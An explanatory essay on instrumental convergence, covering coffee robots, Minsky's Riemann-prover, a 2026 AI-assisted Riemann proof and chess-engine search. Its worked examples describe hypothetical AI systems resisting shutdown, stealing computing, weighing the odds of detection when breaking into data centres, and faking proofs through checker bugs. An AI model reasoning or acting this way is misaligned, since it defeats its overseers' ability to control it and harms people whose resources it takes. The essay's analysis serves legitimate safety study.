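# Narrow goals and open means: when free choice of actions leads AI systems to seek resources and survival

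## What narrow ends and open means are

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals share useful subgoals, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on. It matters in AI safety because it would let people predict some of what a capable AI system will do even when they know little about its purpose. Some of these predictions are alarming. For example, a system with a harmless goal might resist shutdown or take other people's computers and money.

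The standard examples of AI systems seeking resources and survival use odd, small goals, such as playing chess, counting grains of sand or computing digits of pi. They also make a separate assumption, that the system is free to do anything it can think of. A system can have a small goal and a huge choice of ways to reach it, and that choice, rather than the goal, may lead it to seek resources and survival.

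### A robot fetches coffee

Suppose an office robot's only job this morning is to bring a cup of coffee to a desk in a laboratory. Coffee on the desk is its *final goal*, which it pursues for its own sake. On the way, it has to get through a door and keep some charge in its battery. Keeping the battery charged is an *instrumental subgoal*, which the robot pursues because it helps to reach the final goal.

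The robot's *action space* is the set of actions open to it. This space is closed if the builders give the robot a fixed list of routines, such as picking up the coffee, driving from the corridor to the laboratory, and putting the coffee down. It is open if they let the robot send any motor command and any web request, in any order. The robot could then order a cup from the café across the road, or email the caretaker about a locked door, though nobody had listed those plans. A closed action space can still be large. A chess engine chooses among astronomically many sequences of moves, but every one of them ends in another chess position.

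*Search* means going through possible plans, predicting where each one leads, and keeping the one that scores best. It is a major reason open means are so common. According to *Designing Agents*, a section of an AI textbook, the designer of an AI system typically specifies what the system should compute but not how. For example, someone who asks a robot for coffee lets the robot choose the route.

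The *planning horizon* is how far ahead an agent plans. In *Agent Design Space*, another section of the textbook, coffee delivery has an indefinite horizon because the number of steps is not known in advance, but the robot does not plan past the delivery. The module that keeps a legged robot upright has an infinite horizon, since the robot can always fall over later.

A goal's time horizon affects how long survival is useful for achieving it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell is often quoted as saying that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) accept this point in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, but add that survival helps a coffee-fetching robot only until it has fetched the coffee, which might take ten minutes.

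### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

The best-known early list of such subgoals comes from *The Basic AI Drives* by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007; published February 2008). Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, which he called drives, "unless explicitly counteracted". Goal-seeking systems will model their own operation and improve themselves. Self-improving systems will then clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions (numerical scores for outcomes) and behave roughly like the rational agents of economics. Almost all of them will protect their utility functions from modification, and the systems that measure their success from corruption. They will also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use those resources efficiently.

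Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, worked these through for a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players and doesn't penalize any way of doing so. The robot can't win games if someone unplugs it, so preventing that becomes a subgoal. If the roboticist keeps trying, permanently stopping the roboticist becomes one too. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so the robot would have reason to commit break-ins and bank robberies. It would even resist an owner who tried to add checkers to its goals, because playing checkers would leave less time for chess.

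*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) later reduced the survival argument to a conditional. If a system's goal is to play good chess, and it plays no chess while it is off, then it should try to stay on. This follows only if the system can also affect its off switch and can work out that it can. A robot with arms and a model of the roboticist meets that condition, but a program that only outputs chess moves does not.

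Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from March 2008, defined an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to accomplish it. This definition more or less supplies the missing premise, because it leaves the means open from the start. Omohundro also made the substantive claim that closed means do not stay closed once a system is capable enough. A powerful system will treat a barrier as one more problem to solve, for instance by building a proxy to make the changes it cannot make itself. This seems to require that the system can represent what lies beyond the barrier and has some way of getting there.

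The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and standard wording. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he wrote that certain instrumental values are convergent because attaining them would make an agent more likely to reach its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He discussed five categories: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people have no such urge to file a tax return even though doing so serves many of their goals.

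The wording covers situations as well as goals, and an agent's situation includes what it can do. Most of Bostrom's own qualifications concern the agent's situation. An agent without the technology to gather resources easily may find them not worth the effort. An agent whose rivals already hold everything within reach may have nothing left to gather. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for more intelligence of its own, and software that can copy itself exactly need not care much about any particular copy. In each case, the subgoal can weaken or disappear while the final goal stays the same.

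Later philosophers have found an agent's situation harder to model than its goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow represents ignorance about an agent's desires by drawing them at random, but knows of no natural way to do the same for the agent's decision problem, so some of the results depend on which decision Gallow stipulates. Tarsney (2025) similarly argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the mathematical theorems on power-seeking assume a good deal about the agent's situation, and so can lend only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of situations.

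### Ways for a goal to be narrow

A goal can be narrow in subject matter, such as one that concerns only chess, or in duration, like a delivery due by ten o'clock. It can also be narrow in the sense that the system can finish it, so that beyond some point nothing more would count as doing better. A goal can be narrow in one of these ways but not the others. Omohundro's chess robot has a narrow subject, but its score rises with every win and there is no date on which it stops. The robot in *Designing Agents* that has to take out as much trash as possible also has a narrow subject and no stopping point. Ngo and colleagues call goals "broadly scoped" when they apply to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations, and they expect these goals to produce instrumental subgoals on a large scale.

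Whether a system can finish a goal is the hardest of these properties to establish. LessWrong's *Task goal* defines a task as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible within a bounded region of space and with limited time and effort. Its example is the enchanted broomstick in Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, which has to fill a cauldron. Suppose the deadline is one o'clock, and the broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full by then and 0 otherwise. This goal looks finishable because no outcome scores higher than a full cauldron.

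But suppose the broomstick maximises *expected* utility, the average of the scores weighted by their probabilities. With scores of 1 and 0, that average is simply the probability that the cauldron is full. The broomstick can never be quite certain of this. Its camera may be faulty, or its memory wrong. Another bucket of water raises the probability by some tiny amount, and so does the bucket after that:

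p₁ < p₂ < p₃ < … < 1

Each extra bucket is therefore an improvement, and the workshop floods. Bostrom made the same point about an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could go on acquiring resources to keep checking that there are 32 and that they meet the specification.

Bostrom attached a condition, though: the extra checking must have no relevant cost to the agent. A lot hangs on that. Write p for the chance of success on the direct plan, p′ for the chance after a detour to collect resources, and c for what the detour costs by the goal's own measure, on a scale where full success is worth 1. The detour pays only when

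p′ − p > c

The left-hand side is at most 1 − p. For the broomstick, c is zero, so any gain is enough. Gallow offers the opposite case, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would only delay the milk, so c is large, and with a store nearby, p cannot improve much. Gallow's general point is that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might well serve Gallow's ends, but trying to become one would take more time than the wealth is worth to Gallow.

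The broomstick's goal can be partly repaired by having it accept any plan that gives at least a 95% probability of a cauldron at least 90% full, and then stop looking for better ones. It then no longer has an endless series of better plans to pursue, so the goal now seems to be a task in the strict sense. But flooding the workshop also passes the 95% test, so the broomstick is still allowed to choose an extreme plan, even though it no longer has a reason to.

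### Ways for means to be limited

A system's means depend on what it can represent, what it can execute and how long it searches. A thermostat is a simple example of the first limit. *Agent Design Space* describes one with two internal states, off and heating, that divides the world into cold, comfortable and hot. None of the six combinations represents a power cut, so the thermostat has no basis for a plan to prevent one, even though losing power would stop it working.

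A system's *represented options*, the actions and outcomes that its own model or search can consider, may differ from its *physically available options*, which are everything its outputs could bring about. The coffee robot may be heavy enough to hold a door shut against the person coming to switch it off, but if its model contains no such person, that option is available and unrepresented. A language model that can only print text has the reverse limitation, since it can describe a bank robbery in detail but cannot carry one out.

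Search time can be limited by the situation or by the designer. One worked example in the textbook has a system whose plans improve as it computes, while waiting carries a steady penalty. It does best to act after about 2.5 units of time, and after 4.3 it would have done better to go with its first guess. A designer can also simply cap the computation. Yudkowsky, in *Limited AGI*, favours restraint of this sort, in which the system does not run a dangerous search at all, over running the search and trying to make sure that the answer is safe. (The broomstick's 95% rule sits near the border. It makes most sense to count it with the goal, because it settles what counts as finished, and to count a cap on computing time with the means.)

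Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 1.2*, list preferences, planning horizon, representation and computational limits as separate dimensions of design, which suggests that one can vary the ends and the means independently. In practice, they may affect each other. Alignment Forum's *Task AGI* claims only that limited tasks make it possible to limit a system's power, and warns that a system with such tasks would not automatically refrain from improving itself. Yudkowsky adds that particular abilities often follow from more general ones, so it is hard to remove just the unwanted ones. Ngo and colleagues suggest that the means could also affect the ends, because training on tasks with many available strategies could give a system broadly scoped goals.

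### Holding the end fixed

The table sets the two dimensions against each other, with one example for each combination.

| | Closed means | Open means |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow end** | A chess engine that tries to win the current game and can only choose legal moves | A language-model agent with one software task and the run of a whole computer |
| **Broad end** | A program that tries to keep the climate stable for centuries and can only pick one of three fuel-tax rates | A system that tries to make as many paperclips as possible, anywhere and at any time, by any plan it can devise |

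Omohundro's chess robot does not fit neatly into any of these cells. Both it and the chess engine play chess, but the robot has open means and an unlimited number of games to win over an unlimited future. If it robs a bank, either difference could be responsible. A fair test would stay in the top row, keeping a narrow end fixed while widening the means, to see whether resource acquisition and self-preservation appear. If open means are enough to produce these behaviors, they should already appear in the top right cell. If they depend on broad ends, they should be about as rare there as in the top left.

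Wider means can only add plans, so the best available plan never gets worse as measured by the goal. But that plan may not involve gathering resources. Gallow's milk-fetcher could have access to the whole internet and still do best by walking to the shop. Some resource-gathering is also trivial, since even the coffee robot with three routines needs a charged battery. The cases that matter are those where a system gathers more than its task clearly needs, takes what nobody offered it, or acts to stay on when someone is trying to switch it off.

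## Proving one theorem: why a narrow goal can call for more resources

Proving a theorem is about as narrow as a goal can be. It concerns only mathematics, and the work ends once there is a valid proof. Yet in one of the best-known stories about an AI system seizing resources, a machine whose task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the planet into computers to improve its chances. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, credit the story to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* attributes the idea to Minsky only tentatively, and in its version the machine converts the whole solar system and exterminates humanity in the process.

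The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero. These zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. For most of its history, nobody knew whether the hypothesis could be proved. In November 2026, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic proved it together with the company's AI system, Claude, so there is now a real case to compare with the story.

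### The premises

The argument behind the story needs a machine that always chooses the plan most likely to yield a proof. Such a machine will acquire more computers if five things are true:

1. With the computer it has, its chance of success is below 1.
2. More computing would raise that chance.
3. Its model of the world includes some way of getting more computing.
4. It is able to carry that plan out.
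5. The plan costs less than it gains, as measured by the machine's own goal.

The difficulty of the theorem determines whether the machine might fail and whether more computing would help. The machine can get computers only if it can think of a way and has the access to carry it out. The goal mainly affects what the machine counts as a loss, mostly by leaving things out. A machine that values only a proof does not count a stolen computer or a dead bystander. A narrow goal therefore does not hold the machine back, and may remove a restraint, since a broader goal might have included the bystander.

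These premises show only that the machine would seek one more computer. The conclusion extends to the whole planet if the premises also hold for each additional computer.

### A worked example

Suppose a proof within ten weeks is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. The computer that the machine's owners have given it offers a 0.90 chance of success. With a second computer of the same kind, the chance would be 0.99. (The two figures fit together if the computers search independently, since each fails one time in ten and both fail one time in a hundred.)

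gain = 0.99 − 0.90 = 0.09

Acquiring the second computer is worthwhile if doing so lowers the chance of proving the theorem by less than 0.09. If the machine has no option to acquire it, the gain is zero, and the machine works on the proof with a 0.90 chance of success. The goal and the theorem are the same in both cases.

For a machine whose only goal is the proof, the main drawbacks of seeking more resources are risk and time. Suppose it would have to break into a data centre, and the staff would notice and shut it down before it had proved anything with probability d. Its chance of success would then be (1 − d) × 0.99, which beats the 0.90 it has without the data centre only if d is below about 9%. If d is higher, the machine leaves the data centre alone, but only because breaking in would make a proof less likely.

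The incentive to seek more resources also depends on the machine's starting chance of success. If that chance is already 0.999, more resources can add at most 0.001. They may add just as little on a nearly hopeless problem, where doubling the chance from 0.001 to 0.002 adds only 0.001. The incentive is strongest when the machine would probably fail with the resources it has and probably succeed with more.

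Each additional computer also helps less than the one before. A third would raise the chance from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of 0.009, and a fourth would add only 0.0009. If each computer carries a penalty of 0.002, the machine acquires the second and third, then stops. It converts the planet only if the penalty for further computers is practically zero, just as the broomstick faces no penalty for fetching more buckets.

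Deadlines have a less obvious effect. Suppose that getting the second computer takes three weeks, during which the machine makes no progress on the proof. Suppose also that a computer that has not yet found the proof is equally likely to find it in any given week, and that two computers work twice as fast as one. The chances of a proof by the deadline are then:

| Deadline | Keep working on one computer | Spend three weeks getting a second | Gain |
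|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.60 | 0.37 | −0.23 |
| 6 weeks | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 10 weeks | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| 20 weeks | 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.01 |

With a short deadline, stopping to acquire a second computer is a mistake because it uses up time needed for the proof. With a long deadline, the second computer adds little because the first will probably finish in time anyway. With no deadline, one computer will eventually find the proof, and a second improves the chance of success only if something might interrupt the work. So a longer time horizon does not steadily strengthen the case for gathering resources, although it does leave more time in which the system might be switched off.

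The calculation changes again if the system is asked for the proof as soon as possible. One computer would take 4.3 weeks on average and two would take 2.2, so getting a second computer saves time if doing so takes less than about 2.2 weeks. Extra computers wouldn't have helped Gallow's milk-fetcher, who was in just as much of a hurry, because they don't speed up a walk to the shop.

All these figures assume that a proof exists. If the Riemann hypothesis were false, no amount of computing would produce a proof, but a machine that still thought one possible could keep finding reasons to add computers. The problem may therefore be worst when the task is impossible and the machine can't tell.

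### Would most goals give the same result?

One example of a machine with a hand-picked goal can't establish a thesis about a wide range of goals. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow examines the general thesis by drawing desires at random for an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia. Each desire is a function that assigns a number to every way the world might turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes that satisfy Sia better. Gallow then fixes a decision and asks whether any option has a greater than equal chance of being chosen, such as more than one in three when there are three options.

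Sia leans towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or give her more choices later. But Gallow finds no such lean towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. Keeping later choices open is different from surviving or gaining power, though they can coincide in a particular decision.

Gallow proves that for any two options with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour one and infinitely many favour the other. Sia might want a proof and therefore want the second computer. She might also want that computer to stay where it is, or want the data centre to be painted green and left alone. A random draw is no more likely to give her the first sort of desire than the others, so it doesn't favour acquiring resources.

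But a theorem-prover's goal is much narrower than a randomly drawn set of desires. Sia has some preference about almost every detail of the world, and these preferences can easily outweigh a computer's usefulness for any one project. A machine that cares only about a proof has no other preference about where computers end up, so whether it seeks them depends only on their usefulness for the proof. Gallow's results therefore limit how far one can generalise from Minsky's machine, but they don't undermine the argument about the machine itself. Gallow also grants that it is reasonable to think training an AI system for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task, but sets this aside in the analysis.

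Defenders of the thesis also reply that a superintelligent agent could get resources at a much lower cost. Gallow answers that "a cost is something you don't want", so a claim about Sia's costs is a claim about her desires, which are supposed to be unknown. That seems right for Sia, but it is less convincing for the theorem-prover, whose costs are known to be time and the risk of failure. A more capable machine could plausibly break into the data centre faster and with less chance of discovery. If greater skill cuts that chance from 20% to 1%, the break-in changes from a bad plan to a good one, even though the goal is the same.

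### Useful, pursued, or pursued to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as resources, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would likely pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would likely pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

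The step from 0.90 to 0.99 shows only that a second computer would be useful. Thorstad doubts the rest of the argument mainly because agents usually have more than one goal. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Far fewer people would seize control of the world than would rob a bank, and most would not even find the prospect attractive.

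To include this objection in the example, suppose the machine also dislikes stealing, and that a theft would be as bad for it as losing a 0.10 chance of the proof. It then leaves the second computer alone, since stealing it would add only 0.09 to that chance. It would also turn down a whole planet of computers, because it already has a 0.90 chance of the proof and they could add at most 0.10. A machine that wants as many digits of pi as possible has no such limit, so enough computers could outweigh any fixed dislike of stealing. Thorstad calls a general version of this problem "rapid swamping". So it does matter whether a goal can be finished, at least for a machine that has some scruples.

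Minsky's machine has no moral constraints because the story gives it only one goal. Thorstad thinks people worry that someone will build such a machine partly because they imagine engineers writing a crude goal into the system by hand. In Russell's example, a superintelligent system that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test its drugs. When Thorstad put this idea to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad adds that the known cases of AI systems learning the wrong goal often involve very simple systems. One system learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

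The chat with GPT-4o is weak evidence, though. It suggests that the model can treat the harm as a reason not to act, but it doesn't show how much that reason would matter to a model that was stuck on a hard task and could get more computing. The model had nothing to gain in the conversation. Thorstad also admits to bending such scruples "from time to time", and an AI that did the same could still steal a modest amount of computing.

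A defender of Minsky's argument can concede a lot here. Thorstad's target is the argument that AI will disempower humanity, which does need the strongest of the three claims. Someone who runs a data centre has reason to care about Goal Pursuit alone. The strongest claim also has to get past the shrinking returns in the example, where even a cost of 0.002 per computer stopped the machine after two. (Thorstad's paper also disputes the mathematical theorems on power-seeking, which raise separate questions about how to model an agent's options.)

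### The proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof are correct. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland also ran checks, and his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists 175,187 modules, all of which compile without errors. Häggström recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026) that Sutherland had remarked in 2024 that an AI able to prove the hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet".

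Alpöge's announcement, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes a collaboration. Alpöge had the idea of combining two quite different approaches that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the matching situation in number theory. Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The work recorded in his timeline took about six weeks, from a related announcement by OpenAI on 6 October to 16 November.

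Accounts of the instructions are vague. Häggström writes of "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model, and Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, refers to internal Claude models. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published in August, gives the exact wording for an earlier attempt, in which a member of staff told Claude to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis". Claude failed, but it improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. That attempt looks like the dangerous case in the example, because the chance of success was poor and there was a lot to gain from improving it. It produced a useful partial result, which would have been worth nothing in itself to a machine that valued only the full proof.

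The amount of computing is unknown. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a commentator's blog post, points out that Alpöge works at a company with enormous computing resources and has not disclosed how much of them he used. There are hints that he didn't have to ration them. The written-out version of the proof runs to about 60,000 pages, Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Alpöge suspects that most of it is unnecessary. (His original figure of 250,000 pages was a joke.)

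Claude helped find the argument and write the Lean code. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) describes Claude as trustworthy enough to leave unsupervised on a computer for weeks. But that description doesn't establish whether Claude could reach the internet, start new computing jobs or ask for a larger budget during this project, and those details matter most for a comparison with Minsky's machine.

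Some of the five premises clearly held. Failure was a real possibility. According to Mowshowitz, Claude itself put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% when someone asked it for a forecast. More computing power would very likely have helped, at least up to a point, and a model trained on a large part of what people have written can certainly represent ways of getting more computing power. It is unclear whether Claude had the access to act on any of them, or what it would have counted as a drawback.

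The event shows that proving the theorem did not take a planet's worth of computers. One mathematician and an AI system proved it, using whatever computing a single company was willing to supply. This makes the scale of the story, which Bostrom retold in *Superintelligence* in 2014, less plausible. It doesn't refute the reasoning, which assumes only that the machine is unsure of success and can easily get more computers, not that it needs the whole planet. If people supply plenty of computing anyway, the machine also has much less to gain from taking it.

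Snider draws a more hopeful conclusion, that Claude reached superhuman ability in research without "broad desires to do things in the real world". The evidence is mostly that nothing bad was reported. Snider would have expected recently added security procedures to be triggered if Claude had tried to hack into Harvard's mathematics department to find someone else's solution. But the lack of reported trouble has at least two possible explanations. Claude may not have been inclined to overreach, or the barriers may have made overreaching impossible or not worth trying. The finished proof doesn't show which is true. To find out, one would need records of what Claude could do and what it tried, and ideally a second run of the same task with different access.

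Much of the alarm after the announcement was about AI's abilities. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports Yudkowsky's view that people had long named the Riemann hypothesis as the warning sign for dangerously advanced AI. Williams replies that the skill may not generalise far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. That offers limited reassurance about the risk in Minsky's argument, because acquiring computing without permission is largely a coding problem. Häggström names cybersecurity and software engineering as fields where AI advanced enormously over the previous year.

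The finished proof does provide evidence about one shortcut. A system that has to get a proof past Lean could exploit a bug in the checking software to pass off a false proof, which might take far less work than finding a real one. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that this worry grew during 2026, as AI models became very good at finding such bugs. Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers, had not seen any agent try this unless explicitly asked to. He and others still built more checkers, including some that were formally proved correct. Several independent checkers accepted Alpöge's proof, so a trick would have had to fool all of them.

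## Chess engines: strong search with a closed list of moves

It is unclear what Claude could have done to get more computing power while it worked on the Riemann hypothesis. The options open to a chess engine are much clearer. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, is open source, so anyone can read how it picks a move and what it can output. Its goal is about as narrow as a theorem-prover's, and it plays chess far better than any person. Yet there is no known case of an engine like Stockfish trying to get a faster computer or to stop someone from closing the program.

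### How an engine chooses a move

An engine lists the legal moves in the current position, then the legal replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so on. The result is a *game tree*, in which each branch is a move that leads to a new position. Programmers measure its depth in *ply*, where one ply is a single move by one player.

An engine could play perfectly if its search tree reached the end of every possible game. *The Nature of Minimax Search* (Beal, 1999) quotes an estimate that this would take 100 centuries from the starting position, even on extremely favourable assumptions. Engines therefore stop early and give each leaf (a position at the edge of the tree) a score that estimates how good it is for White. They then work back towards the current position using *minimax*, a procedure in which White takes the highest available score at each of its turns and Black takes the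 lowest (Levene and Fenner, *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*).

Suppose White can either capture a pawn with the queen or retreat the queen. If the queen captures, Black can take it, leaving White eight pawns' worth of material behind (−8), or overlook it, leaving White one pawn ahead (+1). If the queen retreats, Black's replies lead to scores of 0 or 0.5. Black would choose −8 in the first case and 0 in the second, so White retreats.

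*Alpha-beta search* reaches the same answer with less work. If the engine looks at the retreat first, it has a move that guarantees at least 0. As soon as it finds the −8 reply to the capture, it can drop the capture without looking at Black's other replies. Modern engines are even more selective. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, describes a trend towards search trees of varying width and depth, with most of the effort spent on the promising parts.

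The leaf scores used to come from formulas that programmers wrote by hand. Stockfish's developers removed the last of its formula in version 16.1, and it now gets its scores from neural networks but still uses them in an alpha-beta search. Lc0, another leading engine, uses a larger network and a different search. It grows its tree one position at a time, following moves that have scored well so far or that the network rates highly and the search has hardly tried. A move's value is the average score of the positions examined beneath it. Lc0 copies the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

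Both kinds of engine are far stronger than people. Elo ratings measure strength from results, and the Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish 18 between 3553 and 3665, depending on thinking time. The highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Engines and people rarely play each other, so the gap is only a rough guide. In Stockfish's own tests, Stockfish 19 is up to 44 points stronger than version 18, which corresponds to scoring about 56% against it. Stockfish and Lc0 are close in strength. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 and Lc0 at 4080, which is within the margin of error, at Fischer Random, a variant that shuffles the starting position and has its own rating scale.

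### Subgoals on the board

An engine's final goal is to win the game, or at least draw it, and along the way it gathers and protects things that help. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) lists 93 concepts from the formula that Stockfish 8, an older version of the Stockfish engine, uses to score positions. They include material (the value of the pieces), mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and king safety, which depends partly on how many pawns shelter the king. Material and mobility look a lot like resources, and king safety looks like self-preservation, though the engine is protecting a piece on the board rather than itself.

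This is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than it seems, because the engine didn't discover those concepts itself. Programmers knew that extra pieces usually win games and wrote the concepts into the formula. AlphaZero is a better test because it was given no piece values. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes positions in which AlphaZero takes more space instead of winning back lost material, or leaves its king in the centre where a person would move it to safety. So it gives up material and king safety when something else helps more, as one would expect if they are only means to winning.

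### Engines that score positions at random

The clearest evidence comes from programs whose scores contain no chess knowledge. Beal and Smith (1994), in *Random Evaluations in Chess*, replaced the leaf scores with random numbers. With a one-ply search, the program played random moves, but its play improved rapidly as the search got deeper, even though deeper searches only collected more random numbers.

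Part of the improvement could come from seeing checkmates further ahead. To allow for this, Beal and Smith used a control program that searched equally deep and recognised checkmate, but scored every unfinished position as zero and chose at random among equally good moves. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Search with Random Leaf Values* describes the set-up. Games that lasted 200 moves went to the side with more material, though few lasted that long. A five-ply search won all 100 games against a random player, although the standard of play was still very low.

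A second experiment isolates the effect better. Both programs counted material, and one also added a random number worth less than a pawn. At five ply, the program with the random number scored 63%. Beal and Smith then made the count more reliable by having both programs play out any captures first, and the program with the random number scored 97%.

The explanation is that a branch with more moves in it has more chances to contain an extreme score. Suppose White has two moves, one that leaves Black two replies and one that leaves Black five. A two-ply search gives random scores to all seven resulting positions. Black would choose the lowest score in each group, so White avoids whichever group contains the lowest of the seven. That is the larger group five times out of seven:

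P(White leaves Black only two replies) = 5/7 ≈ 0.71

At three ply, White's own later choices count too. Suppose White has two possible moves, and Black has only one reply to each. After that reply, White would have 30 moves in the first case and 10 in the second. The highest of the 40 random scores will be among the 30 three times out of four, so the search will usually pick the first move. The search therefore tends to keep White's options open and restrict Black's, even though the scores don't measure mobility.

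Levene and Fenner proved more generally that a search with random scores is more likely to pick one move over another if it never leaves Black more choice, never leaves White less, and is strictly better on at least one count. The proof assumes that, after any given move, all positions at the same depth offer the same number of moves, which is only roughly true of chess. It also doesn't cover trade-offs. In one example, the first move gives Black two replies and White three moves after each, while the second gives Black one reply and White two moves. The first move does slightly better if scores can only be 1 or 2, but the second does better with any wider range. Deeper search doesn't always help either. To show that it does, Levene and Fenner had to assume that good moves lead to much more choice for White, and bad moves to much more choice for Black.

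Mobility matters in real chess. Levene and Fenner cite an analysis of grandmaster games that found a strong correlation between having more available moves and winning. In Kaindl and Beal (1994), an exchange of letters published as *An Answer*, Beal predicted the same effect in essentially all games that people like to play. Go might be an exception, because both players have about the same number of available moves, and that number falls steadily as the board fills. Beal suggested adding captured stones to the random score, but had not tried it.

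Later attempts to reproduce the effect had mixed results. In a 2010 forum thread, *Questions for the Stockfish team*, Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, said (posting as bob) that Crafty stayed above about 1800 Elo even when its scores were 99% random. In the same thread, Shawul reported that Crafty with completely random scores took 59.5 points from 300 games against TSCP, a small and simple engine, compared with 122 on Hyatt's setting. Shawul also reported that another engine, Scorpio, took 7 points out of 300 with random scores.

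Hyatt's explanation was that his setting also turned off selective search. This fits the theory, because when an engine cuts most branches, the number of branches can no longer affect its choice. But the setting also kept 1% of the real score, so Shawul's comparison changed two things at once. The effect is probably real in the full-width searches that Beal and Smith used, but may be weak or absent in modern selective searches.

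The random scores represent a goal that nobody chose. They favour no piece or square, but the program still acquires something useful because of the shape of the tree. Gallow's Sia, with her random desires, also leaned towards keeping her choices open. In the chess program, though, only the options in the tree count. A faster computer would give the engine many more options in another sense, but no sequence of chess moves can lead to one.

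### Why engines don't seek more hardware

Chess engines benefit from hardware, but people seek it on their behalf, and the engine's own search plays no part. According to Beal, IBM's Deep Blue needed hundreds of special-purpose chips to play at world championship level. IBM's engineers supplied them. Users decide how many processor threads Stockfish gets, and the Stockfish team asks volunteers to donate computing time for its development. Stockfish's programmers even made version 19 shut itself down when it receives an invalid position.

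Three restrictions keep a chess engine from planning to acquire hardware or ensure its own survival. Its goal concerns only positions on the board, its model contains only the board, and it can output only legal moves.

Suppose first that we change only Stockfish's goal, to winning as many games as possible over the next century. Its search still covers one game on 64 squares. It can't predict which moves would lead to more games, so the new goal wouldn't change how it plays. If its goal were to own as many computers as possible, no move would bring it closer to owning one, so every position would score the same and it would play terrible chess.

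Suppose the goal is again to win the current game, but the engine has an accurate model of the room, its computer and its operator. It can still only output legal moves. If the operator tends to close the program during dull games, keeping the game lively could help the engine win. If the engine gets extra thinking time in complicated positions, creating them could help too. These modest subgoals would be real cases of seeking survival and resources, but they would probably be rare, because the engine has only a few dozen moves to choose from and a move that influences the operator is often worse on the board.

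Opening only the output has even less effect. If an engine had full control of its computer but its model contained only the board, it could physically start more threads or block the command that closes it, but its search couldn't connect those actions to a win. It might do damage by accident if it issued commands at random, and training could reinforce commands that happened to help without the engine representing why they helped, but in neither case would the engine be planning to acquire resources.

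The largest change comes from opening the model and the output together. The engine could then work out that more threads would let it search deeper, and start them. It would have a reason to take processing time from other programs, slow down its opponent's computer, and prevent anyone from closing it before checkmate. It might also change the position without making a move, as language models can when they play chess with access to the game's files. Like the theorem-prover, the engine would gain little from any of this if it was likely to succeed anyway, as it would be against a beginner. It would gain much more against an equally strong engine.

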